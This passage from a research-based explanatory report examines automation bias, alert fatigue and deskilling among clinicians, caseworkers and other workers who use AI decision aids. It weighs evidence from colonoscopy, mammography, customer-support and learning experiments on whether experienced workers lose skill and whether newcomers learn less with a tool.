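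The course did not fully protect the doctors from flawed advice, but the trial cannot show whether it helped, because every doctor had taken it. The comparison group received error-free advice, so the gap between the groups combines the harm from bad suggestions with the loss of good ones. It does not show that flawed advice was worse than none.

In a mammogram-reading experiment that Sánchez describes in detail, suggestions influenced radiologists much more than most people would expect. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

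| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists answered incorrectly more than half the time. The effect would probably be smaller in real screening, since no patient's health depended on these answers. The radiologists also had only the image and the suggestion, whereas a screener in Allegheny County who doubted a score could listen to the caller and look up the family's records. Many of the wrong scores in Allegheny County were also only slightly wrong.

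### Why people over-rely, lose trust or stop paying attention

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the worker misses a problem because the tool did not flag it. A nurse risks this by taking the lack of a sepsis alert as reassurance. In an error of commission, the worker acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, as when a radiologist changes a correct reading to match the software.

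A good tool can encourage both. Suppose a tool is right in 95 of every 100 cases and checking its advice properly takes five minutes. A worker who checks all 100 cases spends more than eight hours to find five mistakes. Skipping a check usually has no visible consequence, so the worker skips more of them and eventually misses a mistake. If the tool improves to 99 correct cases, the same eight hours of checking will find only one mistake, and the worker will be more tempted to skip checks.

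De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which time pressure and complex tasks increased over-reliance, while having to answer to others for a decision reduced it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people also defer more when the advice is harder to check independently. This may partly explain why the radiologists did so badly.

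The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people stop using a tool after seeing it make mistakes, even if it makes fewer than they do. Aversion is especially likely with risk scores because they predict uncertain events. In Douglas County, about two in three children with the highest score never entered placement. A worker who remembers those children as false alarms will come to distrust even a well-calibrated score. Diagnosis, by contrast, usually has a right answer that the tool might give. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found aversion in prediction tasks and automation bias in diagnostic tasks, which fits the difference between the caseworkers and the doctors described here.

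Alert fatigue is a decline in people's response to warnings after they have seen too many that didn't matter. Suppose a nurse gets 40 alerts in a shift, four of them important, and each takes three minutes to check. Checking them all takes two hours. The nurse soon learns that any given alert is probably false and begins to close them after a glance. If the nurse checks only half of them, more or less at random, about two of the four important alerts will go unchecked.

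The sign of alert fatigue is a falling response to the alerts that matter, rather than a high dismissal rate. A nurse who dismisses the 36 false alarms and acts on the other four alerts is using the system perfectly, although the log will show that the nurse dismissed 90% of all alerts. A hospital can reduce the number of alerts by raising the threshold, but it will then miss more patients. People also disregard warnings for reasons other than false alarms, since the clinical officers in Nairobi often failed to act fully on red alerts that reviewers considered sound.

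### Which remedies have been tested?

One remedy is to tell workers how much to trust each piece of advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomised 72 physicians with AI training who could consult ChatGPT on six cases. The researchers had put serious errors in the advice for three of the cases. One group saw the advice alone. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a rating and a green, amber or red light based on the average judgement of three different language models. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

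This result is encouraging, but the warning lights gave the doctors new information about which advice was wrong, so they may have done better by trusting the lights without getting better at checking the advice themselves. If all the models made the same mistake, the light could be green when it should be red, and a doctor who had learned to rely on it might look even less closely. The trial also tested the two cues together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

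Explanations are another popular remedy, but the evidence on them is mixed. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of presenting a language model's advice to radiologists. Step-by-step reasoning worked best and helped them spot the model's mistakes. A list of possible diagnoses, a format more familiar to doctors, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions, according to *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, a trade-press report on the study. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also warns that explanations can increase people's trust in wrong advice. An agency should therefore test its explanations with some wrong advice mixed in, because workers may like an explanation that makes them worse at catching errors.

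Agencies can also make it harder or easier for workers to disagree with a score. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that a county could presume that high-risk referrals need an investigation unless the team gives reasons not to. This might keep workers from ignoring a useful score, but it may also lead them to follow a mistaken one. In Allegheny County, screeners investigated more than half of the referrals that were mistakenly marked as mandatory.

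Many people recommend that workers record their own judgement before they see the advice, because this makes them think about the case and makes any later change visible. Douglas County's teams worked this way. The transcripts suggest that the teams thought for themselves but tended to defend a decision once they had reached it. Judging first may therefore protect workers from a bad score, but it may also make a good score less useful.

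The available studies don't settle which effect is larger. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, for example, describes a 2026 exercise in which 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after they could use a chatbot. Their accuracy improved, but they all made their own ranking before using the chatbot, so the exercise cannot show whether this helped them resist wrong advice. A proper test would randomise whether people make their own judgement before or after seeing the advice, include both good and bad advice, and count how often each group abandoned correct judgements and kept wrong ones.

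## Do experienced workers lose skill once a tool is in use?

Experienced workers may do worse without a tool once they are used to having it, but the evidence is limited and conflicting. Most of it comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for growths that could become cancer. In Poland, doctors working without their detection software found these growths in fewer patients than they had before they started using it. Studies in Japan and Norway found no such decline. The decline in Poland also happened so quickly that it looks more like a change in attention than a loss of skill.

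### Lost ability and lower effort

Deskilling is the loss of a skill that a worker once had, and it appears as worse unaided performance after a period of using a tool. To measure it, a researcher has to test the same workers without the tool before and after that period, on comparable cases. The researcher also needs similar workers who never had the tool, because performance can change for other reasons:

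deskilling = (fall in unaided performance among tool users) − (fall among similar workers without the tool)

Suppose nurses notice 80% of deteriorating patients before their hospital introduces an alert, and 70% when the hospital switches the alert off a year later. If nurses at a similar hospital that never had the alert fell from 80% to 77% over the same year, the best estimate of deskilling is seven points.

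This calculation cannot separate lost ability from lower effort. A nurse may still be able to recognise a deteriorating patient but have stopped checking for deterioration because the alert usually catches it. If the nurse's performance recovers within days of losing the alert permanently, or as soon as a supervisor asks for extra care, the problem was attention, and the nurse needs better habits. If it recovers only with practice, the nurse had lost some of the ability and needs retraining. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* also distinguishes deskilling from mis-skilling, in which workers absorb a tool's errors into their own judgement, and from newcomers' failure to acquire the skill.

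*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. Once they no longer had the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The system had done those tasks for them, whereas a decision aid leaves the decision to the worker, so any loss of skill should be narrower. *Ontological deskilling*, a paper on medical expertise, lists the usual explanations for such losses: less practice, handing mental work to the software, and a shift from doing a task to supervising it.

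### Bainbridge and the cockpit

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plant operators. Designers automate a plant partly because they consider its operators unreliable, but they leave the operators whatever tasks they could not automate and expect them to take over when the automatic system fails. A failing plant behaves in unfamiliar ways and takes more skill than usual to run, but operators who have spent months watching screens have had little practice. People are also bad at watching for rare faults. Better automation can therefore leave operators less prepared for the failures that remain.

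Studies of airline pilots partly support the claim that experienced workers lose skill once a tool is in use. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) found that pilots with less recent practice were less accurate when they flew a landing approach by hand in a simulator. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots and found their hand-flying skills rusty but mostly intact. The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. If thinking skills fade sooner than manual ones, caseworkers and clinicians have more reason to worry than research on manual flying might suggest. But neither study tested the same pilots before and after they began to use automation, so differences between the pilots could explain some of the results.

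### Four Polish endoscopy centres

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared the same doctors before and after four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen. The centres introduced it in late 2021. They were taking part in a trial in which the software switched on or off according to the date, so doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others.

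The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before and the three months after it arrived. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the software arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years of experience on average.

The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds a cancer or at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. It is a good measure of skill because patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

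| Examinations without the software | Before it arrived | After it arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examinations | 795 | 648 |
| Adenoma or cancer found | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) |
| Adenomas per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Cancers found | 6 (0.8%) | 8 (1.2%) |

The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 10.5. If the patients in the two periods were alike, doctors missed every adenoma in about six more patients per 100. The rate fell at all four centres, and only four doctors improved.

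The rate of advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer, did not change, but doctors found so few of them that the data are consistent with a rise or fall of about half. The total number of adenomas found per examination dropped, though the change was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). The doctors may have missed mainly small growths, or the study may have been too small to show that they missed dangerous ones too.

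### Other explanations for the Polish fall

The patients in the second period were younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, but a larger share were men, who have more adenomas than women. A rough standardisation estimates the effect of each change by multiplying the change in the share of patients by the difference in detection rates. For sex, this is (45.4% − 38.0%) × (30.2 − 22.6), or about +0.6 points. The shares of patients aged 60 or over are estimates based on the median ages and the overall total.

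| | Share before | Share after | Detection rate in this group | Detection rate in other patients | Expected change in overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 38.0% | 45.4% | 30.2% | 22.6% | +0.6 points |
| Aged 60 or over | about 55% | about 49% | 35.6% | 14.8% | −1.2 points |

Together, age and sex account for a fall of about 0.6 points, a tenth of the actual fall. In a regression that adjusted for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues similarly found that the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after the software arrived. The detection rate also fell by 7 to 8 points among younger women, older women and younger men considered separately.

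But the patients may have differed in other ways. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to examine more people from their waiting lists. The study included 795 examinations from before the software was introduced and 1,382 from after, counting those done with and without it. People from the waiting lists may have been healthier than those seen the previous autumn, and in more than a third of cases no reason for the examination was recorded.

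In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the extra work could have tired or hurried the doctors. This is possible, but the count of colonoscopies excludes screening examinations, which had stopped, so the doctors may have been doing other colonoscopies in their place and been no busier than before.

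The results on days with the software also suggest that something else changed. Doctors using it found adenomas or cancers in 25.3% of 734 patients, down from 28.4% before the software was introduced. If the software helped and the patients were the same, the rate should have risen. A change in the patients or the workload would explain why detection fell both with and without the software. Alternatively, the doctors may have searched less carefully every day, with the software making up for only part of the loss.

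All four centres used the software, so the researchers had no comparison group and could not tell how much the rate would have changed without it. Sánchez points out that the season may also have affected the rate, since the study compared autumn with winter.

The fall was also uneven. The detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, and chance could easily explain the men's drop. The rate fell by 12 points at one centre. At the other three it fell from 24.7% to 20.2%, and chance could explain this too. Regression to the mean, in which unusually good results are followed by more ordinary ones, may explain part of the pattern, but it would not normally lower the average across all the centres unless they had all had unusually good results that autumn.

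Even if the software caused the fall, three months is a short time for doctors with decades of experience to forget what an adenoma looks like. The study includes an average of only 39 examinations with the software per doctor, not counting the early cases that the researchers excluded. Lower effort is a more plausible explanation. The doctors knew when the software was off, and Budzyń and colleagues suspect that relying on it made them "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when working without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled less across the image when such software was running. That fits a change in attention, although the experiment measured the reduced eye movement with the software on.

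Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the researchers had no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera out. Shorter times on days without the software would have suggested less effort. Zhou also found it unclear whether the trial had randomly assigned all the later patients to be examined without the software. The fall in detection was probably more than chance, but it is much less certain that the software caused it.

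### Three years in Yokohama

A Japanese study found no decline over a much longer period. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed 53 doctors at one hospital from January 2021 to December 2023 (the number of doctors comes from *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026). The hospital installed detection software in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. The researchers then matched 2,356 patients examined with the software to 2,356 similar patients examined without it.

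In the 2025 conference report *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection*, Misawa, Kudo and colleagues divided doctors into high detectors, who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the software arrived, and low detectors. They tracked each group's unaided work with a cumulative sum, a running score that rises when results fall short of a standard and drops when they exceed it. High detectors kept up a good score without the software, and low detectors showed no significant change. Overall detection rates were 40.5% with the software and 32.4% without it.

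A running score like this is good at detecting poor performance but can miss a decline from excellent to good. If the standard is a 25% detection rate, a doctor whose unaided rate falls from 40% to 32% still beats it, and the score keeps improving, only more slowly. Doctors may also improve over three years through experience, which could hide a loss caused by the software. Like the Polish study, this one had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial that welcomed the findings, points out that the research team included developers of the software.

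In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) raise another concern about the Japanese data. Doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the patients examined without the software but only 16 in the equally large group examined with it. Henry and East suggest that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. The Japanese researchers respond in *Reply to Henry and East* that the cancers averaged about two centimetres across, too large for the software to make much difference, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in ways the matching had missed.

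Their explanation is more plausible, but it weakens their study. If matching left nearly twice as many cancers in the group examined without the software, that group may also have had more adenomas, which would make the doctors' unaided work look better than it was.

The Polish and Japanese results can both be right. The Polish study compared short periods before and after the software arrived, so it could detect a sudden change in habits, but anything else that happened that winter could also have affected the result. The Japanese study followed a long trend, which could hide an early dip if the doctors later recovered. The patients also differed. About two-thirds of those in Yokohama came for screening or because of a stool test, while the Polish study covered diagnostic examinations.

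### Taking the software away in Norway

The study closest to a withdrawal experiment is *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). The researchers followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies, before the doctors had detection software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (any growth on the bowel lining) at least 5 millimetres across.

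Six of the doctors had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study. They found such polyps in 28.3% of patients before they had the software, 26.7% while they used it and 27.2% after losing it. Three of the six did better at the end than at the beginning, and three did worse. The 95% interval for the group is consistent with a final rate of about 23% to 31%, so a fall as large as the Polish one is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. The other seven doctors were less experienced, and their unaided rate did not fall.

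The study could have missed a loss of skill for two reasons. First, the software did not help the six experienced doctors even while they had it, perhaps because they paid little attention to it, and people who ignore a tool are unlikely to become dependent on it. Second, the researchers counted only polyps of at least 5 millimetres. If the Polish doctors missed mainly tiny adenomas, the Norwegian study would not have detected a similar decline.

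Another explanation, from Pedersen and colleagues, is that any harm may disappear once doctors stop using the software altogether. The Norwegian doctors had stopped, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. This would fit a lapse of attention better than a loss of ability. But the doctors in Yokohama also switched between working with and without the software, apparently without getting worse, so switching alone does not seem enough to cause a decline.

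No published trial appears to have randomly assigned experienced doctors to keep or lose a tool and then tested both groups without it. Yuichi Mori, who worked on the Polish and Norwegian studies and on the Japanese conference report, told Lenharo that more studies are needed to confirm that deskilling occurs.

### Does it matter if the tool is always there?

In a survey of US health workers that Lenharo cites, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, describe the change in doctors' skills as "skill reallocation". A doctor who no longer has to scan every frame for growths can spend more effort on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do about each growth. They argue that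 this shift becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the skills people need when the software is missing, faulty or misleading.

In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls a similar worry about keyhole and robotic surgery, that younger colleagues trained in these methods would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, surgeons could handle many of those complications without opening it. In the meantime, some patients presumably still needed a surgeon who could do open surgery.

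A tool can improve results overall even if workers do worse when it occasionally fails. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28% of patients before a tool is introduced, and afterwards in 33% with the tool and 22% without it. If the tool is unavailable one day in ten, the average is still 31.9%. Detection would fall below the original level only if the tool were unavailable more than 45% of the time.

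The calculation assumes that doctors do better with the tool than they did before they had it. In Poland they did not, so if the software caused the whole fall there, patients were worse off even when it was working. Results were more encouraging in a much larger American study, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026), which compared 42 veterans' health facilities that received detection software with 97 that were still waiting for it. The detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with the software and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others, a difference of about five percentage points in the software's favour.

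The American result also helps address a problem that Budzyń and colleagues raise about earlier trials. If doctors who use software on some patients become less careful with the rest, a trial that compares the two groups will exaggerate the software's benefit. Deskilling cannot have lowered the results of the American comparison group, because its facilities did not yet have the software. The American gain was smaller than the one in a review Zhou cites of 44 randomised trials, where detection was eight points higher with such software. This is what one would expect if the earlier trials had exaggerated the benefit, although American doctors who had the software may not have used it every time.

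An average can also hide the worst cases. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, warns that a cyberattack could suddenly leave health workers without the support they have become used to. Such an attack could affect every doctor in a hospital at once, perhaps for weeks. For a pilot, one failure at a critical moment matters more than a small improvement on thousands of ordinary flights.

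Unaided skill also matters when the tool is working, because workers need it to catch the tool's mistakes. Suppose 100 patients have an adenoma and the software marks it in 80 of them. A doctor who still searches carefully finds half of the 20 the software missed, bringing the total to 90. If the doctor's own search gets worse and finds only a quarter of them, the total drops to 85, and five more patients go home with an undetected adenoma.

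Many frontline workers also routinely work without the tool. Douglas County's child protection staff, for example, have no score in an emergency, so they need to keep the skill of judging a family's history themselves.

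## Do new workers learn more or less with a tool beside them?

New workers usually do better work with a tool, but whether they learn more or less seems to depend on how much of the thinking they still do themselves. Customer-support agents apparently retained some of what their software had shown them. In short experiments, people who had used an AI assistant did worse on later tests without it than people who had never had one. Studies of medical trainees have mostly been too small to answer the question. No published trial appears to have followed new caseworkers or call handlers for months and then tested them without their tool.

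Call screeners who joined Allegheny County after August 2016 have never worked without a score. If newcomers glance at the score instead of working through a family's records, they may never become good at judging those records. Medical educators call this never-skilling. It is harder to detect than deskilling because the worker has no earlier unaided performance to compare against. An evaluator has to find similar newcomers who learned without the tool and test both groups unaided.

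### Help that teaches and help that replaces practice

A tool can teach beginners by showing them a good answer when they need it. It can give feedback on every case, while a supervisor may review only a few a week. The clinical officer in Nairobi who listened to a baby's heart because of an alert may check the next baby's without one.

People learn partly by attempting a problem, getting stuck and working out what went wrong. BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) argues that if trainees always see a computer's list of possible diagnoses first, they learn to compare answers but get no practice at producing their own.

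Records of daily work cannot show which effect is stronger, because good work done with a tool may come from the tool or from the worker's own skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that data on AI use capture how people apply existing skills much better than how they form new ones. Researchers can also mistake better performance with a tool for learning. In *Upskilling or deskilling?* (2025), Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues found that eight trainee radiologists graded lung damage more accurately with AI support, and called this upskilling. They did not test the trainees again without the software, so the study shows only that the software helped while the trainees were using it.

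### What customer-support agents did during outages

The best evidence that workers can learn from a tool comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), which studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a business software company. The company gradually introduced a language model that suggested replies during live text chats, and agents could edit or ignore the suggestions. With the tool, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and less skilled agents resolved about 30% more. Agents who had the tool from the start resolved 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a rate that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach. The most skilled agents gained little speed, and the quality of their chats fell slightly.

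The researchers tested what agents had learned by looking at outages, when a technical fault stopped the suggestions for minutes or hours. Chats during outages were 15% to 25% shorter than chats before the tool arrived. During outages, agents who had used the tool for only a month were not much faster than before they had it, but those who had used it for three months were. If they had only been copying suggestions, their speed should have fallen back to its old level.

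Only agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start showed this gain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think these agents learned by trying unfamiliar replies and seeing how customers reacted. But agents chose how closely to follow the tool, so those who learned most may have done so because they were keener to learn.

The outage figures are also noisy, because outages were rare. They suggest that agents were faster without the tool than with it, which would be odd, since chats were shortened by only 10% to 15% when it was working. Customers may have brought different problems during outages, or chance may have inflated the estimate. The data also include how long each chat lasted but not whether the agent solved the problem, and speed can be misleading. In a randomised experiment at the online retailer Alibaba, reported in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), an assistant helped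 agents respond faster but did not reduce how often customers had to try again. Customer ratings rose most for the agents who had started with the lowest ratings and fell for those who had started with the highest.

Clinical officers at Penda Health may also have learned from AI Consult. Korom and colleagues report that the share of visits that initially drew a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among officers with the tool, so officers seem to have started avoiding problems before the software flagged them. This is weaker evidence than the outages because the tool was always on, and officers who expected an alert may have taken extra care to avoid the interruption. Missing vital signs triggered a red alert, so part of the fall could come from officers entering temperature and pulse sooner, which is a good habit but does not show better diagnosis. Penda's coaching and its early changes to the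 software may have contributed as well.

### Programmers, fractions and reading tests

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 software engineers to learn an unfamiliar programming library, a collection of ready-made code, with or without an AI assistant. The engineers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and the assistant could write the full solution on request. On a quiz taken afterward without AI, the assisted group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company behind the trial. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.01), but with so few people the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3. The assisted engineers finished only about two minutes sooner, which could easily be chance.

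The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Engineers without the assistant had run into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned. Seven engineers who asked the assistant only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65% on the quiz. Four who had it write everything averaged 39%, and four who kept asking it to fix or check their code averaged 24% and were the slowest. These groups are tiny, and the engineers chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may already have been more interested in the subject.

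*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. One group practised with a chatbot that already had the answers, then lost access to it without warning for the last three problems. The other group worked without AI throughout. Anyone could skip a problem, and the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up. The table shows the results for those last three problems, after the researchers excluded some participants.

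| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass this check with the chatbot's help. This removed 43 of 163 people from the comparison group and 6 of 191 from the AI group. The second experiment avoided this problem by testing everyone before the AI group got the chatbot. The AI group still solved fewer problems, by 0.20 standard deviations (95% interval 0.03 to 0.36), but the difference in how often the groups skipped problems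 could have been due to chance. The evidence that AI makes people give up sooner is therefore less consistent than the evidence that it lowers their accuracy.

In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the chatbot for answers later solved 65% of the problems, and those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the comparison group. People who had the chatbot but never used it solved 89%, well above the comparison group, even though both groups had practised without help. The people who chose each approach therefore probably differed from the start, in ways that the three easy problems in the first test did not reveal. For that reason, the results for people who asked for hints do not establish that hints are harmless.

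All of these experiments were short and tested people immediately, so they cannot show whether the loss lasts or grows. The participants also had less reason to care about the answers than a clinical officer with a patient in the room, and far fewer chances to learn than a worker who sees similar cases for months. The assistants in the experiments could supply a complete answer, whereas a child protection score leaves the screener to interpret the allegation, and AI Consult comments only after the officer has written something. The experiments are closer to the situation of a trainee who asks a chatbot for a diagnosis before thinking about the patient. The loss could be worse for that trainee, because participants saw the correct solution after getting a fraction problem wrong, while frontline workers often never find out that they were wrong.

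The software fault in Allegheny County provides rough evidence about real frontline workers. Junior screeners, who had always had the tool, made up for wrong scores about as well as senior screeners did. This suggests that the junior screeners had learned to read the records, but it doesn't show how well they would have managed without a score.

### Medical trainees tested without the tool

Many trials have shown that detection software helps trainee endoscopists while they are using it. In *Impact of an artificial intelligence-aided endoscopic diagnosis system on improving endoscopy quality*, for example, six trainees missed 25.6% of adenomas with the software and 38.6% without it. Few studies have tested how well trainees perform without the software after they have worked with it.

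The Norwegian study by Pedersen and colleagues followed its seven less experienced doctors, who had each performed between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, before they had the software, while they used it and after they lost it. They found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of patients before, 39.5% with the software and 36.3% after. Most of the rise from 31.9% to 36.3% came from a change in who performed the examinations, because some doctors did very few in the final phase and those who did the most had started with high detection rates. If every doctor had kept their original rate, the overall figure would still have risen to 35.8%. After allowing for differences between doctors, the researchers found essentially no change between the first and final phases (odds ratio 1.03, 95% interval 0.79 to 1.34). These phases were about 17 months apart on average, so the doctors might have improved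 through practice alone. Without a comparison group, the study cannot show whether the software helped or hindered their learning.

A Polish study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), was more favourable. It compared three doctors who had trained with detection software and three who had trained without it. In each doctor's first 1,000 unaided examinations after training, those who had trained with the software found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, and the others in 30.3%. The researchers suggest that frequent alerts taught the software-trained doctors to inspect the bowel more thoroughly. But the doctors were not randomly assigned, and six are too few for a reliable comparison, even with 6,000 patients. The seven Norwegian doctors' initial rates ranged from 22% to 46%. If the Polish doctors varied as much,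 two groups of three would often differ by five points even if the type of training made no difference.

In *Artificial intelligence-assisted training for proximal caries diagnosis by undergraduate dental students*, Alkattan, Alreshaid and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 82 students to an hour's training in judging tooth decay on X-rays, with or without AI markings, and tested them unaided the next day. The groups scored 27.7 and 27.4 out of 60. Neither group scored higher than before the training, so the trial provides little evidence about whether AI improves or worsens good teaching.

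Trainees can also learn the wrong thing from a tool, and *AI In Dental Education* warns that this mis-skilling can happen at any stage of training. For example, a new child protection worker who uses a score based on past placements might learn that a long official record means present danger. Beginners are probably at greater risk because they have less knowledge to check the advice against, and in the mammogram experiment inexperienced radiologists were the most easily misled. A researcher could test for mis-skilling by putting the same mistake into the advice throughout training and seeing whether trainees repeat it without the tool, and could then correct them. *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education* (Cottingham, 2026) reports that there is little evidence on any of these risks and that the available studies often seem to conflict.

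### Teaching arrangements, tested and proposed

The most encouraging results come from combining software with a teacher. In the randomised trial *ChatGPT-4o with faculty guidance outperforms AI-only and traditional learning in ultrasonography training*, first-year residents got the highest exam scores when they studied with ChatGPT and had discussions with a teacher. Total study time was the same in every group, but the teacher may account for much of the improvement. Software might replace some teaching where experts are scarce. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, a review, describes a trial in which 12 residents learned to assess ultrasound images. Those who used diagnostic software averaged 52, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. Both trials measured results soon after training, and the second was very small.

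Designers can also make a tool guide the learner instead of answering at once. Liu and colleagues describe a trial by Hamsa Bastani and others in which high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version that gave structured guidance reduced the harm but did not remove it. Learners' opinions are a poor way to choose between designs. In the pilot trial *Learning curve analysis of artificial intelligence-assisted ultrasound*, trainee anaesthetists who learned with AI were more confident and satisfied, but their success rates were not significantly different.

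Other arrangements are still proposals. A proposal in BMJ would have trainees attempt a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Nan Liu, a researcher at Duke-NUS Medical School in Singapore, told Cottingham that students should prove they can reason independently before using AI as a clinical tool, then practise finding its errors, and only later learn to work with it. Laurah Turner's team at the University of Cincinnati instead gives students AI exercises from their first year.

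Beginners are often the people whose work a tool improves most, so keeping it from them exposes their patients or clients to more mistakes. An agency could avoid much of this harm by having newcomers practise without the tool on old cases, where an error harms nobody. It could also let them use the tool on live cases but require them to write down their own answer first. Neither arrangement appears to have had a long trial that ended by testing frontline workers without the tool.

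### More workers, and perhaps fewer experts

A tool that lets people work without a skill can still benefit them. Pinchuan Ong and I.P.L. Png studied ride-hail drivers' use of navigation apps in Singapore, according to a summary by the Strategic Management Society. When drivers chose between hypothetical jobs, those who knew the city less well were less willing to take one that banned the app, and would give up more of their earnings to use it. The researchers also randomly assigned 50 drivers to make a trip with or without the app. Those with it were less stressed, judging by their heart rates and own reports. One driver said the job would be impossible without the app.

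The apps therefore increased the number of drivers, but probably not the number of people who know the roads. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an experiment in which people learned less about an area when they followed GPS directions than when they used a map. This hardly matters to most passengers, since the driver still reaches the destination. But in child protection or medicine, someone has to handle the cases that the tool gets wrong, and most future experts will come from the current newcomers.

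The number of future experts depends on how many newcomers stay and what share of them become expert. Suppose a service hires 100 people, 50 stay for five years, and 40% of those learn to handle hard cases unaided, which gives the service 20 experts. If a tool makes the job easier, 70 may stay. The service would then gain 21 experts if 30% of them reached that level, but only 14 if 20% did. It is plausible that more would stay, since fewer new customer-support agents left their jobs once they had the tool. Nobody has measured how the share who become expert changes.

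Employers may also give beginners less chance to become expert. Information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila told Lenharo that AI is likely to take over basic tasks that early-career staff once did, and that future programmers may lack the hands-on experience to understand the foundations of their work. If a worker with two months' experience and a tool can match one with six months', employers have less reason to pay for experience and workers have less reason to acquire it.

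A shortage of experts could eventually make the tools worse too. The customer-support software was meant to spread the habits of the best agents, but those agents came to rely on its suggestions more over time, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their chats. If they contribute fewer answers of their own, there will be less material for training later versions to handle new kinds of problems. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of such a decline during their study.

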